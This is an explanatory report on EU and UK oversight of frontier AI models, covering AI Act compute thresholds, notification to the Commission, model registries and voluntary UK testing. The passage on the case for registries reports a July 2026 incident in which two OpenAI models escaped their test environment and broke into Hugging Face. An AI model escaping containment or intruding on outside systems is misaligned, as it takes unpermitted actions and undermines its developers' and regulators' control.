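# Frontier AI model registries and pre-deployment safety testing in the EU and the UK

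## Frontier models and the bodies that oversee them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means a single model can write software, summarise a contract, answer questions about a blood test and operate a web browser, without separate training for each task. Familiar examples come from Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini series. The European Union and the United Kingdom want to know what these models can do before many people depend on them. The EU has written duties into law for this purpose, while the UK relies mostly on agreements with developers.

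"Frontier model" is a descriptive term with no legal meaning in the EU. The nearest legal category is the general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, which covers models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. Early in 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, wrote that only a handful of companies made such models and that the models in this category would change as the technology advanced. The law presumes that a model belongs to the category once its training passes a fixed amount of computation. A model that passed this threshold in 2024 may therefore be ordinary by now but still carry the extra duties.

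### The model and the product built on it

An AI model is a very large set of trained numbers, called parameters, together with the design that turns an input into an output. People usually use a model through a product that adds at least an interface, and the EU's AI Act calls this product an AI system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built on a GPT model. An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks over many steps, typically contains a general-purpose model and counts as a system, according to the European Commission's guidance on the Act. The Act distinguishes models from systems for legal certainty, according to its preamble (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 97*).

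Most of the Act regulates AI systems according to their use. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists software that ranks job applicants or scores people for credit among the high-risk uses, and social scoring as one of nine banned practices. This approach works well enough for single-purpose software but badly for general-purpose models, because the developer cannot list everything others will build on a model, and a company that uses it to build a recruitment tool cannot see how it was trained. A defect in the model also appears in every product that contains it. The legal definition of systemic risk reflects this by covering only risks that can spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning through the firms between the developer and the final user.

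A reasonable objection to focusing on the model is that models do harm only through some use. The same model is more dangerous with internet access and hacking tools than behind a plain chat window. EU law partly addresses this by regulating both models and the systems built on them. Since July 2026, the Commission's AI Office has generally supervised both when the same company makes them.

### Training compute, provider, placing on the market, open weights

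Training compute is the total arithmetic that goes into training a model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), roughly one addition or multiplication on numbers with a decimal point. For language models a common rule of thumb is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where tokens are the word fragments that the model processes in training. A model with one billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training text comes to 6 × 10⁹ × 1.7 × 10¹³, or about 10²³ FLOP. That happens to be the level at which the Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose, provided it can generate language, or images or video from text. The European Commission's *General FAQ* allows exceptions in both directions, for large models that do only one thing and smaller ones that do many. These are not big models by current standards. According to PPC Land, a trade news site, the Commission's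 guidelines give eight reference models of 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters, with training compute between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Regulators like compute because a developer can estimate it before training ends, when nobody can yet test the finished model. It measures what went into a model, though, and only indirectly what the model can do.

A provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, whether or not users pay. If a telephone company hired a contractor to train a model and released it under its own brand, the telephone company would be the provider. OpenAI, an American company, is the provider of its GPT models in the EU, and providers from outside the EU generally have to appoint a representative inside it. Most firms that adapt someone else's model are not providers, because the Commission's guidelines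 treat them as providers only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training compute. The guidelines show how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, but they do not bind the Court of Justice of the European Union, which is the final authority on what the Act means.

Placing on the market means first making a model available in the EU in the course of business. The law firm Freshfields lists the Commission's examples, which include a cloud service, a public download site, a physical copy and an API (a connection through which other software sends requests to the model). A developer that first offers a model in the EU by opening its API to customers in Germany places it on the market that day, however many customers join later. The definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3* exclude models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the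 market. But the Commission also counts a model as placed on the market if its developer never sells it but uses it in internal processes that are essential to a service for others or that affect the rights of people in the EU. The line between these internal uses and the excluded research is not obvious, and it determines how far the law applies inside a developer's own laboratory.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. One example is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek cannot correct or withdraw the copies that people have already downloaded. The Act grants some exemptions to free and open-source models, but not every open-weight model qualifies. The licence must allow anyone to use, change and pass on the model, the provider must not charge for it, and information on the model's architecture and use must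 also be public. A model with systemic risk gets no exemption, even if it meets these conditions.

### Checking before sale and acting after harm

Medicines are the standard example of a product checked before sale. A company runs clinical trials on a new drug and submits the results to a regulator, and it has to show that the benefits outweigh the risks. Selling the drug is generally illegal until the regulator authorises it. Most ordinary software, by contrast, has been released without a regulator's approval. If it does damage, a court awards compensation or a regulator imposes a fine or orders a change.

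Checking a model before release takes time, and is worthwhile only if the tests predict what will happen in use, which is hard to be sure of when the model has no fixed use. Acting after release works tolerably when the harm is small, someone can trace it to its source, and the seller can withdraw the product. The seller cannot withdraw model weights that people have already downloaded. The harm from a serious cyberattack or a biological weapon would not be small, and quite possibly no one could trace it.

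The AI Act's approach to high-risk systems is close to the one used for medicines. Before selling a system, its provider must complete a conformity assessment showing that it meets the Act's requirements, and for some systems an outside body carries out the assessment. General-purpose models do not need a conformity assessment. The provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, limit its risks and notify the Commission that it exists, but can release it without official approval. These duties start before sale, and the state can intervene even if no harm has occurred.

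### The two systems

In the EU the governing law is the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. All providers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, with some relief for open-source releases. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test for and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines until 2 August 2026, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, does this work, and the Act's references to the Office legally mean the Commission. The Office can call on a panel of 60 independent experts, according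 to *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Office's own evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, to check the work of companies that employ thousands.

The United Kingdom has no frontier AI statute. It relies on the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. AISI tests frontier models by agreement with their developers and has no power to demand access. Other British arrangements for frontier AI also tend to be voluntary commitments. The most recent are the Dumfries House Principles, ten commitments on responsible development that grew out of a meeting King Charles III called in Scotland. The nonprofit Ditchley Foundation drafted them. LaCasse reported in *UK secures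 latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* on 4 December 2026 that the signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. A developer that broke these commitments would face embarrassment, but the principles give regulators no new powers.

### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. One part of the law delayed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, and press coverage often described the whole law as a delay. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) gives two main reasons for delaying these duties: the technical standards that providers of high-risk systems need were late, and so were the national arrangements for supervising and assessing those systems. These reasons have little to do with general-purpose models, because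 the Commission supervises those centrally and their providers already had a code of practice to work from.

| Rules | Date before the Omnibus | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| Commission's enforcement of those duties | 2 August 2026 | unchanged |
| Deadline for general-purpose models already on the market before 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | unchanged |
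| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The National Law Review stated that the provisions on general-purpose models, including those on systemic risk, "continue to apply as planned". The amending text, reproduced in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), supports this, since its changes to the application dates concern only high-risk systems, the marking of AI-generated content and two new bans on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which takes the amendments into account, gives the same dates for general-purpose models as before.

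The third row of the table means, for example, that a model that reached the EU market in March 2025 has until August 2027 to comply. An older model can therefore lawfully lack paperwork that its successor must already have.

### The Code of Practice and who has signed it

The Act defines its duties for general-purpose models broadly. For example, it requires a provider to evaluate a model with "state-of-the-art" tools but doesn't specify which ones. The Code of Practice adds the detail. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. On 1 August 2025, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, declared it adequate. The Code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, and the safety and security chapter is for the few whose models carry systemic risk.

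Signing the Code is voluntary, but providers must meet the legal duties it covers whether or not they sign. A signatory can show that it complies with the Act by doing what the Code describes. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* also promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. A provider that does not sign must comply in another way and convince the Commission that it is adequate. Signing alone does not show compliance, since a signatory still has to follow the Code. For the first year, until 2 August 2026, the AI Office undertook to treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every commitment.

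Under the original Act, the Commission could formally approve a code and give it "general validity within the EU", in the law firm Arendt's summary. The Omnibus replaced the paragraph granting this power with one that only requires the Commission to assess whether a code covers the duties, monitor how well it works and publish a judgement of its adequacy. This makes it harder to see how the present Code could become binding on companies that have not signed it.

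As of September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole Code, down from the about 26 first signatories that Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported. They include Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI, and smaller firms such as Aleph Alpha and Pleias, for which the safety chapter probably matters little. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has accepted the same text as OpenAI on testing for dangerous abilities but must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta said in July 2025 that it would not sign, and it was still absent from the list, as were the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. All three have released prominent open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release. Signing is voluntary, but these companies must show the Commission in their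 own way that any of their models covered by the Act comply with it.

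## What a model registry is and which registers exist

A model registry is an official record of AI models and their developers, kept by a public authority or on its behalf. The Commission's list of Code signatories, by contrast, lists companies rather than models. Most proposals for a registry would include more than names. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), a design for national governments, describes a central database containing ordinary commercial details, such as the developer's legal name and an emergency contact, and safety-relevant ones, such as training compute, security measures and test results. Developers would have to file before giving the public access to a model.

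Other industries have long had similar registers. A firm that makes or imports more than one tonne of a chemical a year in the EU must register it with the European Chemicals Agency. One use of company registers is to name someone who can accept legal papers for a company, so that others can sue it.

### Four arrangements that share the name

People use "registry" for at least four arrangements, and much of the disagreement over registries comes from mixing them up.

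To get a licence, a developer applies to an authority, which judges the application against a standard and can refuse it. Nobody may release the model without the authority's approval. A notification system requires much less of the state. The developer tells the authority that a model exists or will exist, and then continues its work. A developer that fails to do this breaks the law and may be fined, but the model does not need official approval to be legal.

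The authority writes the entries in a public list, and anyone can read them. A model may be missing because it falls outside the criteria, its name is confidential, or the authority is late in adding it. A product database records what companies sell, such as a tool that ranks job applicants, but the model inside the tool does not need an entry.

| Arrangement | Who enters the data | Who can read it | What follows from being absent | Example |
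|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Developer applies, authority decides | Authority; the public usually sees who holds one | No lawful release | Medicines; no frontier model in the EU or UK |
| Notification | Developer | Authority | Breach of a duty, possible fine | AI Act, models with systemic risk |
| Public list | Authority | Everyone | Often nothing in law | AI Act, Article 52(6) |
| Database of products | Seller, or sometimes the user | Mostly the public | Breach of a duty if the product should be there | EU database of high-risk systems |

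The best-known proposal does not fit neatly into any row. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposes that developers file confidentially with the government, as they would under a notification scheme. It would also make it unlawful to deploy an unregistered model or buy its services, so failing to register would have the same effect as lacking a licence. The registry is still not a licensing scheme, because developers would have to describe the model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities but would not have to show that it is safe.

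The difference between a registry and a licence depends on how officials treat a bad filing. Hadfield and colleagues would let them remove a model from the registry for inadequate or deceptive disclosure. An official who removes a model because its developer lied about training compute is enforcing disclosure, but one who finds the description of a model's dangerous capabilities "inadequate" and removes the model until the developer runs more tests is more or less operating a licence.

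### The EU's list of models with systemic risk

Under the AI Act, providers must notify the Commission of models that meet the criteria for systemic risk, and the Commission must then ensure that a list of these models is published and kept up to date. The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, makes publication subject to intellectual property rights, confidential business information and trade secrets. It sets no date for the first list and does not specify what an entry must contain, so a list of names alone would arguably be enough.

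The European Commission appears not to have published the list by early December 2026. Its notice on the start of enforcement in August does not mention a list of models, though it announced a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a list of more than 180 organisations that had signed a different code, on labelling AI-generated content. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), citing the German technology site heise, reports that the Commission would not say in September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, which model versions were available in the EU. This does not prove that no list exists, but the Commission could have pointed to a current public list if it had one.

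The European Commission states in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that providers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, and that the AI Office has been receiving information from providers since August 2025. So the EU probably has a working confidential registry but not a public one.

Confidentiality seems to explain only part of that gap. The name of a model that anyone can buy is hardly a trade secret. The existence of a model still in training could be one, because the duty to notify can arise well before launch, and rivals would value knowing that a company was training something of that size. A sensible reading is that the Commission may withhold unreleased models and technical details of released ones, but may not use confidentiality to withhold the whole list.

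The missing list matters more because customers, journalists and members of the European Parliament cannot tell from a product's name what the law counts as a model. The European Commission treats all versions that a provider derives from the same large pre-training run (the long first phase of training on bulk data) as one model, even if the company sells a later version under a new name. It admits that working out whether a release is legally a new model may require technical details that are not public. A product launched in autumn 2026 could therefore legally be a model that reached the market before August 2025 and has until August 2027 to comply. A list matching product names to legal models would make this clear, while a list of model names alone would help less.

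A provider left off the list still has the extra duties, which apply from the moment its model meets the criteria. According to the Commission, an employer that buys staff licences for a model already on the EU market does not have to check that the model complies. Hadfield and colleagues, by contrast, wanted buyers to ask for proof of registration. In 2023 they also objected that the draft AI Act would put details of large models in a public database. The final Act moved closer to their position, with a confidential notification and a much less detailed public list.

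### The EU database of high-risk systems

Articles 49 and 71 of the AI Act set up another register, which is usually the one press coverage refers to as "the EU's AI database". It records AI systems with high-risk uses. The Commission's examples include scoring exams and sorting CVs. Each system's provider enters the data. According to the copy of the Act's annex on SpringLex (2024), the fields include the EU countries where the system is available, a copy of its declaration of conformity with the Act, and instructions for use. Providers leave out the instructions for systems used in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control. McKernon and colleagues describe the database as mainly a contact directory, which slightly understates its usefulness, since a regulator can check a declaration of conformity.

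The database would still make a poor register of frontier models, because even the most capable model in Europe could lawfully be missing from it. If a company builds a recruitment tool on one of OpenAI's models, the tool needs an entry, however simple it is, but the model does not get its own. If another company sells the same model as a programming assistant, which is not a high-risk use, nothing goes into the database.

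The Digital Omnibus kept the basic duty to register high-risk systems, and the August 2026 version of the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* still includes it. But the Omnibus delayed the high-risk rules, so the database will be far from complete until they apply. When the Commission proposed the Omnibus, it also wanted to reduce the registration burden for systems that work in a high-risk area but perform a task that is not itself high-risk, such as tidying up the format of job applications. A company hoping to rely on that relief should check the amended Article 49 rather than the proposal, because the final law differs from the proposal elsewhere. For example, the proposal tied the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of technical standards, while the final law set fixed dates.

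### Registers of government tools and the position in the UK

Britain's nearest equivalent is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a common form on which public bodies describe the algorithmic tools they use to deal with the public or make decisions about them. Anyone can read the completed records on the government's website. Government policy, not an act of Parliament, requires departments to publish them, so a missing record is embarrassing but does not make the tool unlawful. New York City has had a similar register since a mayoral order of 2019. It lists each tool's name, agency and purpose, and the date it came into use.

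A register like this helps citizens find out whether a computer was involved in a decision about them. It would include a department's chatbot if the department reported it. No UK register would show that a laboratory in London or San Francisco had finished training a new model. AISI learns about frontier models from developers that agree to work with it and from the news.

Registers elsewhere also had other purposes. China's covers algorithms that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, and developers file after release, within ten days of publication. The closest thing to a frontier register was the reporting requirement in President Biden's 2023 executive order, which made developers tell the US federal government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. McKernon and colleagues noted in 2024 that no existing model qualified, and President Trump revoked the order in January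 2025.

### The argument for registering frontier models

The case for a registry rests on four premises: a state cannot oversee models it does not know about, developers know about them before anyone else, filing is a small burden, and a threshold can identify the right models. Some of these premises are stronger than others, but if all four hold, a registry is an easy way to give governments information they need.

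**A state cannot oversee or test models it does not know about.** Hadfield and colleagues wrote in 2023 that policymakers knew only what companies had chosen to disclose, and that even the companies could only guess what their rivals were building. Famous developers publicize the models they release, and AISI tests those models without a register. But an agency can't rely on publicity to find a model in training, a model that a company uses only internally, or a model from a developer that nobody is watching.

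An incident in July 2026 is weaker evidence for registries than it first appears. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had got outside their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. With a register, the AI Office would have known that the two models existed, but it would still have needed a prompt incident report to learn what they had done. The register would have been useful for finding out whom to call and which model the report was about.

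Hadfield and colleagues also expect a registry to separate careful developers from suspicious ones. They concede that most developers who register will mean no harm, but think those who avoid registering deserve a closer look. However, somebody has to learn of an unregistered model by other means before they can notice that it is missing from the registry. McKernon and colleagues would require business customers to check a public portal before using a model, much as banks must verify who their clients are. Customers would face fines for using a model that should have been registered and wasn't. This could work well for models that companies sell to other companies, but a model that its developer keeps to itself has no customers to check its registration.

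A company has to reserve a lot of computing capacity before it trains a frontier model, so the Commission expects providers to estimate training compute before a large run begins. No outsider has that information so early. But the developer does not yet know what the model will be able to do. McKernon and colleagues give this as a reason to require registration only before public release, when test results exist. They add that early filing would fill the register with experiments that are never released. OpenAI, for example, announced GPT-3 as a family of eight models but released only some of them.

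They accept that a model can do harm before release, through theft or loss of control during testing, but leave this for later policy. Postponing it is hard to defend after the Hugging Face incident. Developers could file a short notice when training starts and a full entry at release. This would avoid most of the difficulty of registering early, because the notice needs only facts the developer already has.

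**Filing would take little work.** Developers should already have much of the information McKernon and colleagues ask for, and would not have to submit their models or training data. To limit the number of filings, the proposal would let similar models share one entry and require a full filing for a new version only if it exceeded the best earlier one by a margin such as 20% in size, compute or training data. Developers would confirm or correct their entries twice a year. A US proposal from September 2024 would have required quarterly reports, which McKernon and colleagues thought would add work without adding much information.

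The larger drawback is probably that the information could be stolen once it is collected. A full register would describe the designs, security arrangements and dangerous abilities of the most advanced models in one place, which would make it a target for spies. McKernon and colleagues therefore recommend collecting as little as possible and letting the public see only whether a model is registered. This protects the sensitive details but gives up most of the public scrutiny that other registers allow.

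Developers also worry about what a registry will turn into. McKernon and colleagues say theirs is not meant as a first step towards excessive regulation, but they list measures it could later support, including licences, compulsory outside tests, limits on who may use a model and mandatory off-switches. Some of these may be good ideas, but a developer reading the list can reasonably expect registration to lead to further obligations. A Canadian parliamentary exchange on openparliament.ca shows how quickly a proposal can grow beyond registration. An MP described a possible federal registry in which companies would also evaluate risks and present a plan for reducing them, and suggested to a witness that the witness found this too complex. Most of that complexity comes from the risk plan, so it is not an objection to recording that a model exists.

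**A threshold can pick out the right models.** This is the weakest of the four. Hadfield and colleagues wanted a line at or slightly above GPT-4, then the leading model. McKernon and colleagues turned the idea into numbers, and a model would have to be registered if it met any one of these conditions:

- at least 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute
- at least 10¹⁴ tokens of training data
- at least 10¹² parameters active while it runs
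- at least 10²³ FLOP, if the developer trained it mainly on data about areas such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, or if it makes harm in those areas easier

The EU presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times lower than the general compute threshold on this list. Meta's Llama 3.1 shows what the gap means in practice. Its largest version has 405 billion parameters and used about 1.6 × 10¹³ tokens, so the rule of thumb for training compute gives

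6 × 4.05 × 10¹¹ × 1.6 × 10¹³ ≈ 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

That is nearly four times the EU threshold but well under half of the one McKernon and colleagues proposed. The model also falls below their thresholds for tokens and parameters. One of the best-known models of the year therefore counts as "frontier" under the EU threshold but not under their proposal, though both are reasonable and date from the same year.

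Both thresholds also go out of date. Training methods improve, so a given amount of compute produces a more capable model each year. A fixed threshold then covers models that have become ordinary and misses smaller ones that have become dangerous. The standard remedy is to keep adjusting the threshold and to designate individual models below it, and EU law lets the Commission do both. But these powers take time to use. In February, *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that, according to an internal document, the Commission had given low priority for 2026 to rules on the criteria for designating models.

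A badly set threshold does less damage in a registry than in a licensing scheme. If the threshold is too low, a registry makes some developers fill in an unnecessary form, whereas a licensing scheme would delay products. This is a decent argument for starting with a registry, but it gets weaker with every extra duty that lawmakers attach to registration.

### Whether companies' own reports amount to a registry

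Leading developers publish long reports on their new models, often called model cards or system cards. These can describe a model's abilities, tests and safeguards in far more detail than any registry entry would. Someone could easily collect them all on one website, but it is unclear whether that collection would count as a model registry.

A collection of company-published model reports is not a registry, because each company decides which models get a report, what goes in it and when it appears. Company authorship alone would not disqualify it, since companies also write the entries in most official registers. If a model has no report, the reader cannot tell whether the model does not exist, the company thought it too minor, or the company preferred to say nothing. No consequence follows in any of these cases, whereas if a registry is incomplete, someone has broken a rule.

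The reports are also hard to compare. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that providers still partly define for themselves what "frontier" and "safe" mean, and that they aren't required to disclose choices such as when to stop testing. Two companies can both report that a model passed its safety tests even if one stopped testing much sooner. A registry with fixed fields would make simple facts like training compute easier to compare. It would help less with these choices unless it included specific fields for them, which would make the form longer.

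A small change in the law would turn the documents that companies now publish into a registry. A statute would require a report with certain fields for every model above a set threshold, and a public office would keep the index and follow up on missing entries. The companies might not have to change the documents at all. The UK could do this without giving AISI any power to test a model or delay its release.

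## Which developers must notify the European Commission

A developer must notify the European Commission when it trains, or knows it will train, a general-purpose model for the EU market using more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Most AI companies never come near that threshold. The rule is harder to apply to models close to the threshold, models built from other models, and models that are more dangerous than one would expect from their training compute.

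### How a model enters the systemic-risk class

Article 51 of the AI Act, whose wording Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* reproduces, classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission can also decide to classify a model this way if the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total, unless the provider shows otherwise.

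A model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP is not presumed to pose systemic risk, but it can still belong to that class. On the plain wording of Article 51, a model that matched the best in the world with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP would qualify. In its answers to providers, however, the European Commission says it does not expect developers below 10²⁵ FLOP to notify it or comply with the safety duties unless it has designated their model. The Commission could close this gap by adding benchmarks that trigger the duty to notify, but it reportedly gave rules of this kind low priority for 2026.

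### Two weeks from knowing

Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or the provider learning that it will. Notification is usually due before training starts, because the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call for an estimate of training compute by then. A developer has two weeks to notify if its estimate is above 10²⁵ FLOP. If the estimate is lower, the developer must track its compute during training and after release, and notify the Commission if the forecast rises above the threshold.

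The notice is short. The developer gives the model's compute to two significant figures and explains how it estimated the figure, including any approximations. It sends the notice through EU SEND, a confidential filing platform described in the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The developer needs to include test results only if it wants to argue that its model is an exception, and there may be nothing to test yet. The AI Office learns from the notice that a large model is coming and who is building it, but very little about what the model will be able to do.

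### Counting the compute

Take a model with 400 billion active parameters that its developer trains on 20 trillion tokens. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the active ones are those that do the work. The rule of thumb gives

6 × 4 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This model (Model A from here on) is at almost five times the threshold, so its developer must notify the Commission. The guidelines offer the formula only for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. For other models, the total number of parameters would overstate the computation, so it makes sense to use the number active for each token.

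A developer can also estimate training compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the training time in seconds, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed the chips actually reach. In one example, the European Commission assumes a chip with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, running at half that speed. At this rate, training Model A on 20,000 chips would take about 56 days and pass 10²⁵ FLOP on the twelfth day. If the developer makes its estimate on 1 March, it must notify the Commission by 15 March, even if training starts in April.

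The total should include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The Commission's main examples are these:

| Counts | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Tests and other purely diagnostic work |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer throws away | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| The earlier training of any weights that the developer merges into the model or starts from | Training a larger "parent" model from which the new model learns |
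| Any other compute that directly updates the parameters | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers |
| | Experiments that only taught the researchers something |

The estimate must be accurate to within 30% in the provider's best judgement. A developer could therefore report 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith for a model that took 1.04 × 10²⁵. That is a fairly wide margin for a legal threshold, though the duty to keep monitoring should narrow it as training continues.

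The lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP, which indicates a general-purpose model, doesn't trigger a notification. The consultation draft set it at 10²², according to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. The Commission raised it after concluding that the models below 10²³ in its sample were research projects by universities and non-profits, which it did not think the Act should cover.

The threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations applies only to general-purpose models, so a model that just forecasts the weather falls outside these rules however much compute its developer uses to train it.

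### Distillation and reinforcement learning

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Suppose a company trains a 30-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, some or all of them generated by Model A. Training takes roughly 6 operations per parameter for each token, or 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total. The 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train Model A doesn't count, but the compute used to generate the text does, unless the text is public. Generating a token takes roughly 2 operations per parameter, so each trillion tokens from Model A adds 8 × 10²³ FLOP. If Model A generates 5 trillion of the tokens, the total is 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the company doesn't have to notify the Commission. If it generates all 15 trillion, the total is about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the company does have to notify.

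A company can therefore easily stay below the threshold while its small model gains many of the large model's capabilities. This is probably the biggest flaw in the counting method. There is a reasonable case for excluding the large model's compute, since its provider should already have notified the Commission, and counting the same compute again for every small model derived from it would fill the register with minor models. But the small model's developer may be a different company with weaker safeguards.

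It's less clear how the guidelines treat a cheap "mini" model that a company distils from its own large one. They can be read as treating it either as a version of the large model, sharing its legal status, or as a new model with its own compute count. The Commission mentions distillation as one of the techniques that make models hard to tell apart.

Compute used for reinforcement learning also counts towards the notification threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. In reinforcement learning, the developer lets a model attempt many tasks and adjusts its parameters in favour of the attempts that score well. A model that took 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pre-train crosses the threshold if reinforcement learning adds another 3 × 10²⁴, even if it has been on sale for months. The compute used to generate the attempts, including the failed ones, should count because they are in effect private synthetic data. The pre-training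 formula leaves out all of this compute. The European Commission expects providers to track the total throughout the model's life, though a developer might argue that training after release should not count, because the Act's preamble refers to activities that improve a model "prior to deployment".

### Arguing that a model is an exception

A provider that notifies the European Commission may argue that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof and can use actual or forecast benchmark results to try to show that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission looks for arguments "manifestly calling into question" the presumption of systemic risk, and it considers how far the model exceeds the threshold.

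The standard changes over time because "most advanced" does not refer to a fixed level of ability. A model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have been near the top in 2023 but is far behind the leaders in late 2026, so its provider has a decent case that it is not among the most advanced, and a stronger case than Model A's provider has.

Lawyers can also disagree about what the provider must disprove. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that high-impact capabilities are not enough and that a model must also present a systemic risk, which the Act defines separately.

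The Commission accepts in principle that a provider could concede that its model is among the most capable and still argue that it is harmless, but not if the argument rests on safeguards. A company can't remove its model from the class of models with systemic risk by citing filters that block questions about nerve agents, because the model itself still poses the risk that the filters reduce. This seems right, because otherwise a provider could use its safeguards to escape the duty to maintain them.

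Filing an argument does not suspend any duties. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end on the day the provider learns of the decision, but the provider must notify again if the facts change substantially. If the Commission intends to reject it, the provider can see a draft of the decision and respond before it becomes final.

### Designation by the Commission

The Commission may designate a model below the threshold on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the AI Office's scientific panel of independent experts. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, reproduced by Prighter, include the model's number of parameters, the quality or size of its training data, the compute, and its kinds of input and output. The European Commission adds that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive, which matters for models that run AI agents.

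*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a biology model trained with a tenth of the threshold compute (10²⁴ FLOP), partly because of its unusual inputs and outputs. The Commission can designate models below the threshold, but only if they are general-purpose. It usually checks whether a model generates language, or images or video from text, and it treats models of weather or physical systems as too narrow. Supporters of designation would have to show that ESM3 can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. A specialised model that is useful for making a pathogen could still fall outside these rules if it can't do a wide enough range of other tasks.

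A designated provider takes on the extra duties when the Commission informs it of the decision. It can ask for a reassessment once six months have passed, but only for reasons that have arisen since the decision. If a provider should have notified the Commission but did not, its duties start from the moment the model met the condition, and the Commission may fine it for failing to notify.

### Firms that modify someone else's model

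A third of Model A's original training compute is 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough for about 6.7 trillion tokens of further training. If a company fine-tunes Model A with more compute than that, the Commission takes it as a sign that the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk have changed significantly. The company would then be a provider and have to notify the Commission, which presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities.

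Hardly any ordinary business comes close to using enough compute to become a provider. A bank that fine-tunes Model A on 10 billion tokens of its own documents uses 2.4 × 10²² FLOP, about 0.15% of that threshold. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack, a technology news site, that many European businesses modify existing models and should not be "unduly burdened" for small changes.

If the modifier doesn't know how much compute the original model took and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant threshold. That is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for any other general-purpose model. A firm that modifies Model A without a compute figure therefore faces a limit almost five times lower than a firm that has one.

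The one-third rule is based on compute, but some dangerous changes can take very little of it. For example, a firm could fine-tune Model A to stop refusing harmful requests using far less than 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Because the figure is only indicative, the Commission could still argue that the firm had significantly changed the model's systemic risk and become a provider. The firm would reply that it had relied on the published test. The Commission expects few modifications to meet the test at present and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

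### Foreign developers and Chinese open-weight models

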